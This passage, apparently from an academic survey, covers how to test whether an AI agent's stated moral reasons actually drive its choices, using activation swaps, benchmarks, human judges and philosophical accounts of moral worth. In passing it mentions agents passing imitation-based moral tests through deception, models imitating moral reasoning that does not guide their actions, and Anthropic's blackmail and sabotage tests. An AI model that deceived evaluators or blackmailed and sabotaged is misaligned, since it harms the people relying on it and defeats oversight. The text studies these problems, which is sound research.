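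In the bridge example, suppose that every rescue requires crossing the bridge. A researcher runs the network on a scene with only a person on the bridge, and the network waits. The researcher then repeats the run, but inserts the state for "someone is drowning" from a run on another scene. The network should now decide as if it faced the dilemma. It should attempt the rescue if rescuing has priority (δ₁ < δ₂), and still wait if the person on the bridge has priority (δ₂ < δ₁).

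Waiting would be ambiguous, though, because the network would also wait if the inserted state had no effect. The researcher can check whether the state has an effect by inserting it into a scene with nobody in danger, where both orders predict a rescue. The table also includes swaps in the other direction, with invented results for 20 swaps of each kind.

| Scene | Inserted state | Rescue has priority | Bridge has priority | Result |
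|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody in danger | someone drowning | rescue | rescue | 19 rescues |
| person on bridge | someone drowning | rescue | wait | 17 rescues, 3 waits |
| someone drowning | person on bridge | rescue | wait | 18 rescues, 2 waits |
| dilemma | nobody drowning | wait | wait | 18 waits |
| dilemma | nobody on bridge | rescue | rescue | 20 rescues |

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the theory's prediction. The order that puts rescuing first predicts 92 of the 100 results correctly. The opposite order still predicts 62 correctly, because the two orders make the same predictions for three of the five kinds of swap. On the 40 swaps where their predictions differ, the first order is right 35 times and the opposite order 5 times. A theory could therefore score 62 per cent even with its priorities reversed.

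Showing the network a real dilemma would be an easier way to find out which reason it puts first. Swapping activity between scenes adds evidence about how the network reaches its choice. For example, the swaps could reveal that a robot looks up every scene in a list. Such a robot might have only a number for the scene as a whole, with no separate state for "someone is drowning" to move between scenes, so the swaps should fail.

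In a real network, the state for a fact is seldom a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, looks for it by learning a mapping φ that turns the activations h into new coordinates, a few of which stand for the fact. The swap then has three steps:

1. Compute φ(h) for both scenes.
2. In the first scene's coordinates, replace those that stand for "someone is drowning" with the second scene's.
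3. Apply the reverse mapping φ⁻¹ and let the network finish its run.

Training adjusts φ so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the theory's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new swaps.

### Mappings that fit almost any theory

Since the researcher trains the mapping to agree with the theory, the mapping may do the work that the theory attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that this can happen in an extreme form. If φ can be as complicated as one likes, then any algorithm can be mapped perfectly onto any network, under five assumptions:

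- the possible inputs can be listed one by one
- every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs
- some activation at each layer can produce each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The bridge example shows roughly how this works. Suppose the researcher uses only scenes with at most one person in danger, so both priority orders match the network's ordinary behaviour. Each scene produces distinctive activations, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can detect that a swap has combined "person on bridge" with "someone drowning" and convert the result into an activation that leads to a rescue. A different mapping can convert it into one that leads to waiting. Both orders then have an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, although the network may have no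 priority at all.

Showing the network a real dilemma would rule out one of the two orders, because the network's ordinary behaviour would contradict it. It would not rule out theories that predict the same behaviour but propose different mechanisms, such as one in which the network compares two reasons and one in which it uses a list of verdicts. Causal abstraction ought to distinguish between these theories.

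The problem also arises in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate node, for the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, it reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent even in language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

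One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Linear mappings, which can do little more than rotate the activations, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose with the model's own performance. Restricting φ in this way assumes that networks store facts linearly. Sutter and colleagues accept that the theorem does not threaten such tests, but cite evidence that networks store some facts in other ways. A linear test could then miss a reason that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

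Another reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists. Finding it could require knowing every input in advance, and a mapping learned from some examples may not work on others. In the experiments, however, the flexible mappings also worked on new examples of the same kind, so a test on similar sentences is too easy. For the bridge example, a researcher could train the mapping on drowning scenes and then test it on a fire in which someone blocks the stairs. A mapping that merely recognises combinations of drowning scenes should fail this test.

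The random networks also suggest a control. A researcher can fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network and report both accuracies, much as a control task compares a probe's success on real and random labels. A score of 92 per cent on the trained network is almost worthless as evidence if the untrained one scores 90, but if the untrained one scores 55, training has probably produced something that resembles the theory. Somewhat reassuringly, the flexible mappings did not fit everything. In a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent, although Sutter and colleagues think a larger mapping would have succeeded.

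The objection applies less directly to the steering studies. Yu and colleagues calculated their directions from differences between sets of scenes rather than training them to produce particular ratings. They did choose the layer by its effect on the ratings, but choosing a layer gives much less freedom than training a complicated mapping.

### From one traced decision to a priority

A researcher who does not yet have a reason theory to test can start with an attribution graph, which traces a single output of a language model back through features. The circuits of Arora and colleagues do much the same with neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Dasdan and colleagues cite, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace computations through a large model.

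Suppose that in the graph for a bridge dilemma, the person in the water adds an estimated 3 to the score for crossing, the person on the bridge subtracts 2, and the form of the question adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Ablating the feature for the person on the bridge should raise the total to 3.5. If it rises only to 1.7, either the estimate was wrong or other features represent the same fact.

Even an accurate attribution graph of one decision is not yet a reason graph. In this example, the form of the question contributes to the decision but is not a moral reason. To find a priority, researchers would have to trace many differently worded dilemmas and check whether the features for the two people keep their roles. They could then write the result as a reason theory and test it with swaps on new scenes.

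The moral experiments of Yu, Raimondi, Lee and their colleagues measure questionnaire ratings, judgments of intention and the tone of revised text, but not which of two conflicting reasons prevails inside a network. Dasdan and colleagues propose a standard they call mechanistic alignment, which a model meets if the morally relevant features of a case cause its verdicts even when the wording varies. Testing for it would require changing the network's activity and measuring the effect on its verdicts. It would also require comparable prompts without moral content, real paraphrases and several responses to each prompt. Raimondi and colleagues collected several responses to each scenario but kept the prompt's wording fixed, because small changes in wording are known to alter people's moral judgments.

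## How people judge an agent's reasons

Tests of fidelity can show that an agent ranks a parcel above a life, but not that this ranking is wrong. Whether the reasons in a structure are good is a moral question, which researchers usually put to people such as philosophers, survey participants or those the agent will affect. Their judgments are evidence of moral adequacy, although judges can be careless, biased or too easily impressed by good prose.

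These judgments do not show whether a stated reason reflects how the agent chose its action. A panel would rightly approve of the reason "I stopped because someone was drowning" even if the robot that wrote it stops at the same square whether or not anyone is in danger. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

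### Cases with the relevant facts already picked out

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. In all but one, the models had to give verdicts, and 52 papers compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning, and none investigated whether the models' justifications were the real grounds for their verdicts.

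Snoswell and colleagues object mainly to what they call moral packaging. In almost every paper, the model receives a short case that its author has already reduced to the relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. A packaged version of the bridge dilemma states that a person is drowning, whereas an unpackaged version might be ten minutes of camera footage in which one of several swimmers stops waving.

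An experiment in *Discerning What Matters* suggests that models look better at moral reasoning when cases contain few irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues asked members of the public to compare pairs of answers to moral cases, some from models and some from people. With 12 published cases, four of the six models did better than people at picking out the relevant facts. With 12 new cases that buried these facts among irrelevant details, that lead disappeared and three models did worse than people. The estimated chance that a judge would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a person's fell from about 53 to 41 per cent. Some of the drop may be due to unfamiliarity, since the models could not have seen the new cases in training.

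Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models without using human judges. They point out that AI-written answers increasingly contaminate online surveys, and that a model can judge moral sensitivity in others only if it has it itself. So they had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added irrelevant stories, details or chat histories to the cases and compared the new lists with the old. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, well above the 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

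The models evidently kept most of what they had listed, but this measure could miss it if they dropped one decisive fact. The measure pairs each item with the most similar item on the other list and averages the similarity scores. If a model listed five facts and left out the drowning person once noise was added, four perfect matches and one poor match of 0.6 would still average 0.92. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could be perfectly stable by giving generic answers.

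### Scoring reasoning against experts' criteria

For *MOREBENCH*, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote down in advance what good reasoning about a case should include. The benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it must act itself. Each criterion covers one point, such as identifying a consideration, explaining a trade-off or avoiding harmful advice, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. A language model then checks which criteria a reasoning trace meets.

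A trace scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight. An invented list for the bridge dilemma might give +3 for noting the drowning person, +3 for noting the danger to the person on the bridge, +2 for comparing the two risks and −2 for treating the person on the bridge as a mere obstacle. A trace that notes both people and treats neither as an obstacle, but never compares the risks, earns 8 of the 10 points and scores 80, even though it lacks the step that would show which reason prevails. The paper's formula, taken literally, would reward a trace for meeting a negative criterion, which is presumably a slip.

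The 14 models in the study, all from 2025, were weak at integrating different considerations. On average they satisfied 47.9 per cent of the criteria for this, according to the table of results, though the text gives 41.5 per cent. They satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice.

The criteria do not seem to favour particular verdicts. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, the two sets averaged scores of 0.53 and 0.55.

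By this measure, the largest model did not reason best in any of the five model families, and the smallest reasoned best in three. The researchers suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while smaller ones write longer traces that meet more criteria. They therefore also report a score corrected for length, which is the original score divided by the average trace length in thousands of characters. On this score, the largest model came first in every family except Gemini. But the correction penalizes length so severely that the ranking depends heavily on how much one values brevity. A model that scores 60 with traces of 2,000 characters drops to 30, below a model that scores 40 with traces of 1,000 characters.

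If the researchers' explanation is right, the uncorrected score also penalises a model for considerations it took into account but did not write down. When a company keeps a model's full reasoning private, the traces are usually summaries, which may also omit considerations. A model may therefore score low because the text leaves out considerations that were part of its reasoning.

In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within an assigned moral framework. They averaged 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. These scores show at most a difference in skill, not the partiality to certain frameworks that the paper reports, because the models did not choose which framework to use. Even the difference in skill is uncertain, since each framework had its own 30 dilemmas and its own criteria, and the criteria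 for virtue ethics may have been harder to meet.

### Reasons that fit what the agent sees

Video avoids some of the packaging that Snoswell and colleagues criticise. *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses first-person clips in which the camera wearer is about to act. For each of 190 clips, annotators made a graph linking the visible facts to the reasons they provide, and those reasons to the actions they support. A language model produced graphs for another 1,230 clips. Unlike the bridge robot's graph, these do not rank reasons by priority, so they show what counts in favour of each action but not which reason prevails.

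Twelve models saw frames from about five seconds of video and had to propose actions and justify them. Another model converted their answers into graphs, and a program compared these with the annotators' graphs. The overall score is

R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3),

where Q_A measures agreement on the actions, Q_F on the facts, and Q_S on which facts and reasons support which action. In one clip the camera wearer has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL-8B proposed serving it over the net. The proposal scored well for similarity because it was also about playing badminton, but the model's reasons concerned the general flow of a rally and missed the player waiting for the shuttlecock.

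Because the overall score is a cube root, wrong reasons lower it less than they lower the support score, Q_S. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasons for each action in the annotators' own graphs with wrong ones, the overall score was still 0.830, which corresponds to a Q_S of about 0.57 if the scores for actions and facts are perfect. Anyone who wants to know whether a model has the right reasons should therefore look at Q_S separately.

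The best of the 12 models had an overall score of only 0.385, but this does not mean that its actions were mostly unreasonable. Three people who each chose an action for 30 of the clips had an average agreement of 0.257 with the annotators' actions. The models averaged between 0.281 and 0.386 when asked simply what they would do next, though Li and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison. It is likely that the annotators listed only some of the reasonable actions for the badminton clips and that the program gave too little credit for the others, which would explain why people also scored low.

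### The Ethical Turing Test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. In an Ethical Turing Test, as Dargasz describes it, observers assess whether an agent's decisions or actions are ethically adequate. Anderson and Anderson used such a test to check moral principles that their program had worked out through a dialogue with ethicists. The test, which *GenEth* also describes, compares the judgments that follow from the principles with ethicists' own judgments. The two matched on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 per cent. Since the principles came from ethicists, the agreement mainly shows that the program captured and extended their views.

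Other versions ask people to rate moral reasoning without telling them who or what wrote it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated the quality of moral evaluations before learning that a computer had written some of them, so their opinions of computers could not affect the ratings. Snoswell and colleagues found seven papers with some form of moral Turing test, and several of these report that judges rated models' answers at least as highly as people's.

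*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) argues that such tests are not enough. A test built on imitation is open to deception, and an agent whose reasoning is inadequate can pass it. Judges see the agent's output but not how the agent arrived at it. Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead, which requires engineers to design a system that explicitly represents how norms lead to its decisions.

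Dargasz proposes showing judges the robot's reason graph alongside its conduct. They could then check whether the robot follows its reason theory and whether the theory captures what matters in the scene, and point to the rule that needs changing. Judges need to see both the graph and the conduct, because the bridge robot could act well without having learned the right priority, or act badly despite having sound rules. It would be sensible to record their verdict on the conduct before showing them the graph, because a reassuring graph could make them more lenient.

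The proposal suits Dargasz's robot because the robot's graph is part of the program that controls it. A graph extracted from a language model might not describe the model accurately, in which case the panel would only be getting another plausible text. Researchers would have to test the graph's accuracy before showing it to the panel. Dargasz also notes that requesting this kind of assessment amounts to asking a moral judge for feedback. If the people who taught the robot also assess it, their approval is not an independent check on the reasons they taught.

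### Who may serve as moral judge

Dargasz ultimately wants a person or group, such as the system's stakeholders, to replace the program that acted as moral judge in her experiments. She argues that not just anyone should be able to impose their moral convictions on others through a robot. She is wary of relying on public opinion because it may rest on vague intuitions, and because doing so risks assuming, without argument, that popular approval is what makes an act right. She suggests involving ethicists and starting the robot with a few reasons and priorities that many ethical theories support. Feedback could then refine them.

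There is little evidence that ethicists judge particular cases better than other people do, although they know many distinctions and objections that others overlook. In the second experiment of *Discerning What Matters*, members of the public rated philosophers' answers no higher than other people's on any of five measures. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday dilemmas, or the raters may have failed to recognise it. The study also used answers from only nine philosophers. Having philosophers rate the answers would not resolve the question, because choosing the raters means assuming whose standards are right.

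Even if ethicists do judge better, they may not have the right to decide how much risk other people should bear. The people who use the bridge have a strong claim to a say because they could end up in the water. The delivery company also has a stake, since it benefits from a robot that seldom stops. A public body could balance these interests, but people would need to be able to challenge its decisions. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) proposes a framework for challenging the decisions of such agents, and notes that this is difficult because people can base their challenges on different ethical theories.

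### When judges disagree

People seem to agree more about what counts as a reason than about what to do. When two annotators independently described 20 of the clips in *NORA*, their agreement was 0.91 for reasons and 0.61 for the final choice of action. In terms of a reason graph, this would mean that judges often accept the same rules but disagree about their order.

Agreement between judges can also look stronger than it is. In the second experiment of *Discerning What Matters*, an average of 73 per cent of raters sided with the majority on which of two answers was better. But each comparison had only about eight or nine raters, and if they had all chosen at random, about 64 per cent would still have been in the majority. The raters agreed more than chance would explain, but they still disagreed a great deal.

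Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, and that combining their judgments can produce inconsistent or unreasonable results. Suppose the robot's parcel contains medicine that a patient across the river urgently needs. Three judges rank its duties as follows.

| Judge | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rescue | do not push | deliver medicine |
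| B | do not push | deliver medicine | rescue |
| C | deliver medicine | rescue | do not push |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's priorities form a cycle. A and C put rescuing above not pushing, A and B put not pushing above the medicine, and B and C put the medicine above rescuing. If the robot learned all three priorities and every pair of duties conflicted in a scene, each of its rules would be defeated by another. None would bind, and the robot would have no obligation to anyone. A fair vote can therefore cause the same fault as contradictory corrections from two judges.

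Snoswell and colleagues prefer to judge an agent by whether it is reasonable rather than by whether it matches a correct answer. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons that its verdicts are actually based on, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. By this standard, judges A and B could both approve of a robot that always puts rescuing first, even though B would have chosen differently.

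This helps with evaluating a robot but not with deciding what to teach it. The engineers could leave disputed rules unranked, but the bridge robot would then choose at random and treat similar cases differently. Somebody still has to rank the rules, and people who preferred a different ranking need a reason to accept the decision, such as a fair procedure for appointing the judges.

### Whether bad outcomes should change a judge's mind

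Dargasz argues against scoring her robot by how many people it rescues. Such a score makes sense if the right action is the one with the best expected results, and she designed the robot not to depend on that theory. But she thinks outcomes can be useful for diagnosis. If a priority regularly leads to bad results, the judge may reconsider it and teach the robot a different one. In the runs with random drowning times, her robot pushed hundreds of people into the water, which would be a good reason to reconsider.

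A judge should first find out why the results were bad. If someone drowns after the robot waits one step when the risk is small, the cause may be bad luck. If rescues keep failing, the rescue network may be unable to find people. A new priority would not help in either case. A simulation allows a better test because engineers can run the same scenes with the opposite priority and compare the results.

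Some judges will hold that pushing an innocent person into the water is always wrong, however many drownings it prevents. Dargasz mentions the usual objection to such views, that refusing to break a rule even to prevent a catastrophe is fanatical. Judges who accept this objection need not let every small difference in outcomes decide, because they can set a threshold of harm above which breaking the rule is allowed.

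Dargasz sketches a rule under which not pushing takes priority if the robot can wait and still keep the expected return from the rescue above some threshold. Otherwise, the rescue takes priority. Suppose the return is the chance of saving the swimmer and the threshold is 50 per cent. The last column shows an alternative rule, under which the robot crosses only if crossing raises that chance by at least 20 percentage points.

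| Chance if it crosses at once | Chance if it waits | Dargasz's rule | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | wait | wait |
| 90% | 40% | cross | cross |
| 10% | 5% | cross | wait |

In the last row, Dargasz's rule makes the robot push someone into the water for a rescue that will almost certainly fail. A judge might not foresee this when choosing the threshold, but would notice it in the results. The alternative rule avoids this by comparing the two options.

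Both thresholds are moral choices, and Dargasz argues that the moral judge, not the programmer, should set them. A judge who sets them by looking at results risks overfitting to one simulation, as the agent trained on rewards did.

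## Whether an extracted structure is evidence of moral reasoning

Suppose researchers extract a reason structure from a robot, confirm by swapping activity that it matches how the robot decides, and show it to a panel that approves of every rule. Philosophers who accept these findings could still disagree about whether the robot reasons morally, because they differ about what moral reasoning requires. On the conduct view, reliable moral conduct is enough. On the causal view, representations of reasons and their ranking must cause the agent's decisions. On a more demanding view, the agent must also understand why the reasons count, or care about them. On the character view, stable dispositions to act well matter more than explicit reasons.

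We can compare these views using three robots that make the same choices on the bridge. Each rescues a drowning person even if someone is in the way.

- The look-up robot has a table of verdicts. An engineer recorded what a good agent did in every possible scene, and the robot copies it. If a scene consists only of the positions of the robot and two people on a seven-by-seven grid, the table needs 49³ = 117,649 rows.
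- The taught robot has the reason theory that Dargasz's robot acquired from its judge.
- The spread-out network learned from rewards, and none of its units has an ethical label. Let D be 1 if someone is drowning and B be 1 if someone is on the bridge, and let both be 0 otherwise. A "sum unit" has the activation D + B and a "difference unit" has D − B. The network attempts a rescue if 0.5 × sum + 2.5 × difference is above zero.

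### Conduct alone

On the conduct view, a reason graph is useful if it helps to predict what a machine will do, and there is no further question about whether the machine really has those reasons. A drowning person, for example, has little interest in why a robot came to help. People also credit one another with moral reasons based on what they do and say, without inspecting anyone's brain. The philosopher Donald Davidson developed this approach into a programme called "radical interpretation", which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes as working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from their behaviour alone.

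Some definitions in machine ethics are just as undemanding. Floridi and Sanders, for example, count anything capable of causing moral good or evil as a moral agent. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest treating this definition as a stipulation with a practical purpose. Even a very simple machine can harm people, so engineers should design it to do less harm, whether or not anyone could hold it responsible.

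Reliability does not settle how much credit an agent deserves. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* defines the moral worth of an action as the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it, and separates this from how desirable the action is. Two equal gifts to Oxfam may be equally desirable but differ in moral worth, if one person gives out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged it. Arpaly also imagines a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably lead to right actions. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices for the sake of profit, would be perfectly reliable there, but he would still act rightly by accident in one sense, because he does not respond to what makes fair prices right. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superior book.

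Conduct that is right by accident is also a practical worry, even if, as a defender of the conduct view can reply, nobody needs to praise a robot. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example by Abel and colleagues that shows why. An agent does not know whether the "ethical" thing to do is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking scores 1 point if baking is right, killing scores 3 if killing is right, and the agent can ask a companion first. If asking carries no penalty, wrong choices score nothing and both possibilities are equally likely, then baking at once scores an average of 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2. Abel and colleagues regard asking first as the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this policy is moral only incidentally, because it is sensible only in that it maximises expected reward.

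If the companion always answered "cake", this agent would never kill anyone, but it would kill as soon as it got the other answer. Tests would reveal this only if somebody thought to include that answer. Knowing the agent's reasons is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about its conduct.

### Reasons that cause decisions

The causal view rules out this kind of accident. It requires that the agent's representation of the drowning person produce the rescue, and that the ranking of reasons determine what the agent does when those reasons conflict. The agent need not be conscious or have feelings. Haas and colleagues set a similar standard in their roadmap for evaluating moral competence. They count morally appropriate outputs as competence only when the agent produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

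Chalmers argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. A list of active concepts is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a network that represents that someone is drowning might take this to be true, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it to work out what would follow. So a reason graph describes a network correctly only if its nodes for facts correspond to something like beliefs and its nodes for obligations to something like goals.

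Chalmers also separates attitudes active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. In a network that worked like the bridge robot, the facts of the scene would be in the activations, and the rules and priorities would mostly be in the weights. This is another reason a list of active units does not reveal a priority.

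Chalmers sets the long-term challenge of "thought logging", or building systems that record an AI's most relevant attitudes over time. In the bridge dilemma, a log might show that the robot believes someone is drowning, believes someone is on the bridge and aims to attempt a rescue. To capture the robot's reasons, the log would also have to show that the belief about the drowning person produced the aim and that the belief about the person on the bridge counted against it.

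People disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or desires, since these are usually taken to require a mind. Chalmers avoids the dispute by allowing generalised attitudes, which don't require one. A thermostat, for example, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. The causal view can use the same idea, but the example also shows that its requirements are weak, since a device with two sensors and one priority could meet them.

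### Competence and causes of the wrong kind

A reason can also cause the right action in the wrong way. Suppose that detecting a drowning person overloads a robot's processor. The robot halts at the water's edge to cool down, and the person grabs hold of it and climbs out. The robot's representation of the drowning person made it halt, which saved a life, but it did not halt in order to help. A swap test could fail to distinguish this from halting to help, because inserting the state for "someone is drowning" into another scene would make the robot halt there too.

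Philosophers call this the problem of wayward causal chains, and Susanne Mantel's account of acting for a reason is partly a response to it. According to Mantel (2018), in *Determined by Reasons*, an action performed for a normative reason "manifests the agent's normative competence" with respect to that reason. Cunningham, in *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, sets out the three abilities involved:

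- an epistemic competence, which reliably produces beliefs that match the facts
- a volitional competence, which reliably produces motivation to do what those facts favour
- an executional competence, which reliably produces actions that match the motivation.

The overheating robot lacks the volitional competence. It would halt even if the swimmer were too far away to reach without moving. Experimenters can look for such failures by changing the scenario so that the reason calls for a different action, such as throwing a rope or keeping a distance.

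The account also helps describe what went wrong in Dargasz's experiments. The simulation supplied the facts, so the robot hardly needed an epistemic competence. Its reason theory provided the volitional competence, and its rescue network provided the executional one. When Dargasz moved the square where people fell in, only the executional competence failed. Even some of the rescues that still succeeded may not count as acting for the reason, if the robot merely came across the person on its way to the old square.

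Mantel denies that her account is causal, because a reliable sign of a belief can trigger the volitional competence in place of the belief itself. Cunningham objects with the case of Cassidy, who is so ashamed of breaking promises that she represses any belief that she has made one. Her analyst has told her that these repressed beliefs make her right eye twitch. One day she feels the twitch, sees a lunch date in her diary, infers that she believes she promised to go, and goes. Cunningham doubts that Cassidy is responding to her promise, since a repressed belief is not available to her in reasoning. If the belief itself must trigger the competence, Mantel loses her motivation for denying that the account is causal.

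A language model could be in a similar position. Suppose its activations encoded that a user was in danger, but its reasoning did not use this information. If a separate program then sent the model a message that its danger detector had fired, the model might respond well, but it would be responding to the message.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Determined by Reasons* questions how much the account explains, since saying that people who act for reasons show a competence to respond to reasons may not add much to saying that they act for reasons. This is a fair complaint about the account as a theory, but the account is still useful for testing a machine because it distinguishes three abilities that can fail separately.

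### Caring about what makes an action right

The person who saved a child from a burning house in the hope of a reward may have had all three competences, but on the more demanding view something was still missing. Markovits (2010) argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that an action has moral worth if the reasons that motivate it coincide with the reasons that make it right. Arpaly agrees that the agent must respond to the features that make the action right, and adds that deeper moral concern deserves more praise.

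An agent can meet these conditions without knowing it. Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner and resolves to turn him in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. On Arpaly's reading, Huck can't do it because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, so he acts for a moral reason that he would not recognise as one. A researcher who extracted Huck's reasons from his deliberation would conclude that he ranks property above friendship, and would wrongly predict that he turns Jim in.

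Arpaly's example of Ron shows that wanting to do right is not enough either. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, but he spares her because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. His verdict is correct and his motive is moral in a sense, but he responds to a morally irrelevant fact. He would pass a test that checked only for a prohibition on killing and a wish to be moral.

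Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, defends a rival account, on which a morally worthy action requires both concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the action is right. An artificial agent could respond to drowning people without representing rightness at all. Its actions would then lack moral worth on Sliwa's account, but not necessarily on Arpaly's.

Concern is hard to measure even in people. Arpaly treats it as an intrinsic desire and names three fallible signs of it: the agent's emotions, what the agent notices, and how much it takes to stop the agent from acting. One could test the third by raising the reward for delivery until a robot abandoned a swimmer. But the taught robot would never do so, because its program gives control to the rescue network whenever a rescue is binding. By this measure it would show more concern than any human, only because of how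 Dargasz arranged its modules. So resisting a reward seems to be evidence of concern only if the agent could have given in.

Which reasons are the right ones also depends on which moral theory is true. Markovits finds that her account has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and counts this against utilitarianism. Presumably the difficulty is that utilitarians think a rescue is right because it maximises overall welfare, which few rescuers have in mind. In the rule Drowning → Rescue, the drowning could therefore be what makes the rescue right on one theory and only a sign that it is right on another.

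### Understanding why the reasons count

Alison Hills emphasises understanding instead of concern. She takes moral understanding to consist of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she discusses why it might be wrong to rely on other people's word about moral matters. One possible reason is that we should gain and use our own moral understanding.

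The taught robot accepted whatever the judge told it. If it met someone trapped by a fire on the shore, it would need another correction, because it has no rule about fires. Anyone who understands why drowning is a reason for a rescue can see that the fire is a reason too. The robot also can't explain its rule about drowning except by citing the rule.

Children also learn moral reasons by being told, so the fact that someone else supplied the rule need not be the problem. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony in which the listener is mainly expected to defer from cooperative testimony, which it argues can be a source of understanding. The judge's corrections are closer to the deferential kind, because the robot cannot ask why a fact matters or try out a different case. Jahn and colleagues allow that an agent inside GRACE might in principle challenge its reason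 theory, though the human or institution advising it would keep the final say. This would make the exchange more cooperative, but the agent would need some grasp of why the rules matter before it could challenge them sensibly.

Language models can explain at length why drowning and fire are both reasons for a rescue, which Huck probably could not do, but their explanations may have no influence on what they choose. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. How well an agent explains moral reasons therefore may not show whether it acts on them.

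Hills's list of abilities may also be too short. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account cannot explain why first-personal experience is important for achieving it. If people come to understand the danger of drowning partly by having been afraid, a machine without such experiences would lack one route to understanding, though it might have others.

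### Stable dispositions

Someone who dives in to save a swimmer may have no reasons in mind, and few people would admire the rescue less for that. The character view takes this as the normal case. A good agent notices the danger and acts, and any explanation comes later. The view also suits the practical need to know how a machine will behave when its incentives or the people around it change, since a graph extracted under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Unlike the conduct view, the character view is concerned with the tendency behind a good record, including what the agent would do in cases that have not come up.

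Arpaly replies that a stable disposition is only evidence of what matters. Her example is Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in 26 years. His attendance reflects well on him if he is devoted to his students, but not particularly well if it comes from a blind work ethic that he would also have shown managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Similarly, passing Anthropic's tests of blackmail and sabotage would not reflect particularly well on a language model if it passed them through a general habit of restraint.

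Deep concern also does not have to be long-standing or show itself everywhere. Arpaly thinks that a teacher who became devoted to his students a few months ago, after reading a novel, may be as devoted as Steve, and notes that a corrupt lawyer may return a borrowed book more promptly than an activist who has dedicated her life to global justice. A model's lapse in one kind of case is therefore weaker evidence against its good conduct elsewhere than it may seem.

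On Mantel's account, people can act for a reason either by reflecting on it or just by being disposed to respond to it. The *Notre Dame* review asks whether someone could act for a reason once without having any such disposition. Mantel answers that the person may have a disposition that stronger ones nearly always suppress. The problem hardly arises for a program that always does the same thing in the same scene. But a language model that samples its words partly at random might recommend a rescue once in a thousand runs, and it is doubtful that it acted for a reason then.

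### The three robots compared

The table gives the verdict of each view on the robots.

| View | Look-up robot | Taught robot | Spread-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
| conduct | passes in the listed scenes | passes while its networks work | passes in the tested scenes |
| causal | fails | passes | passes if joint changes to its units work as predicted |
| understanding or concern | fails | fails on understanding, no evidence of concern | open |
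| character | no disposition beyond the table | stable in some conditions | depends on new kinds of case |

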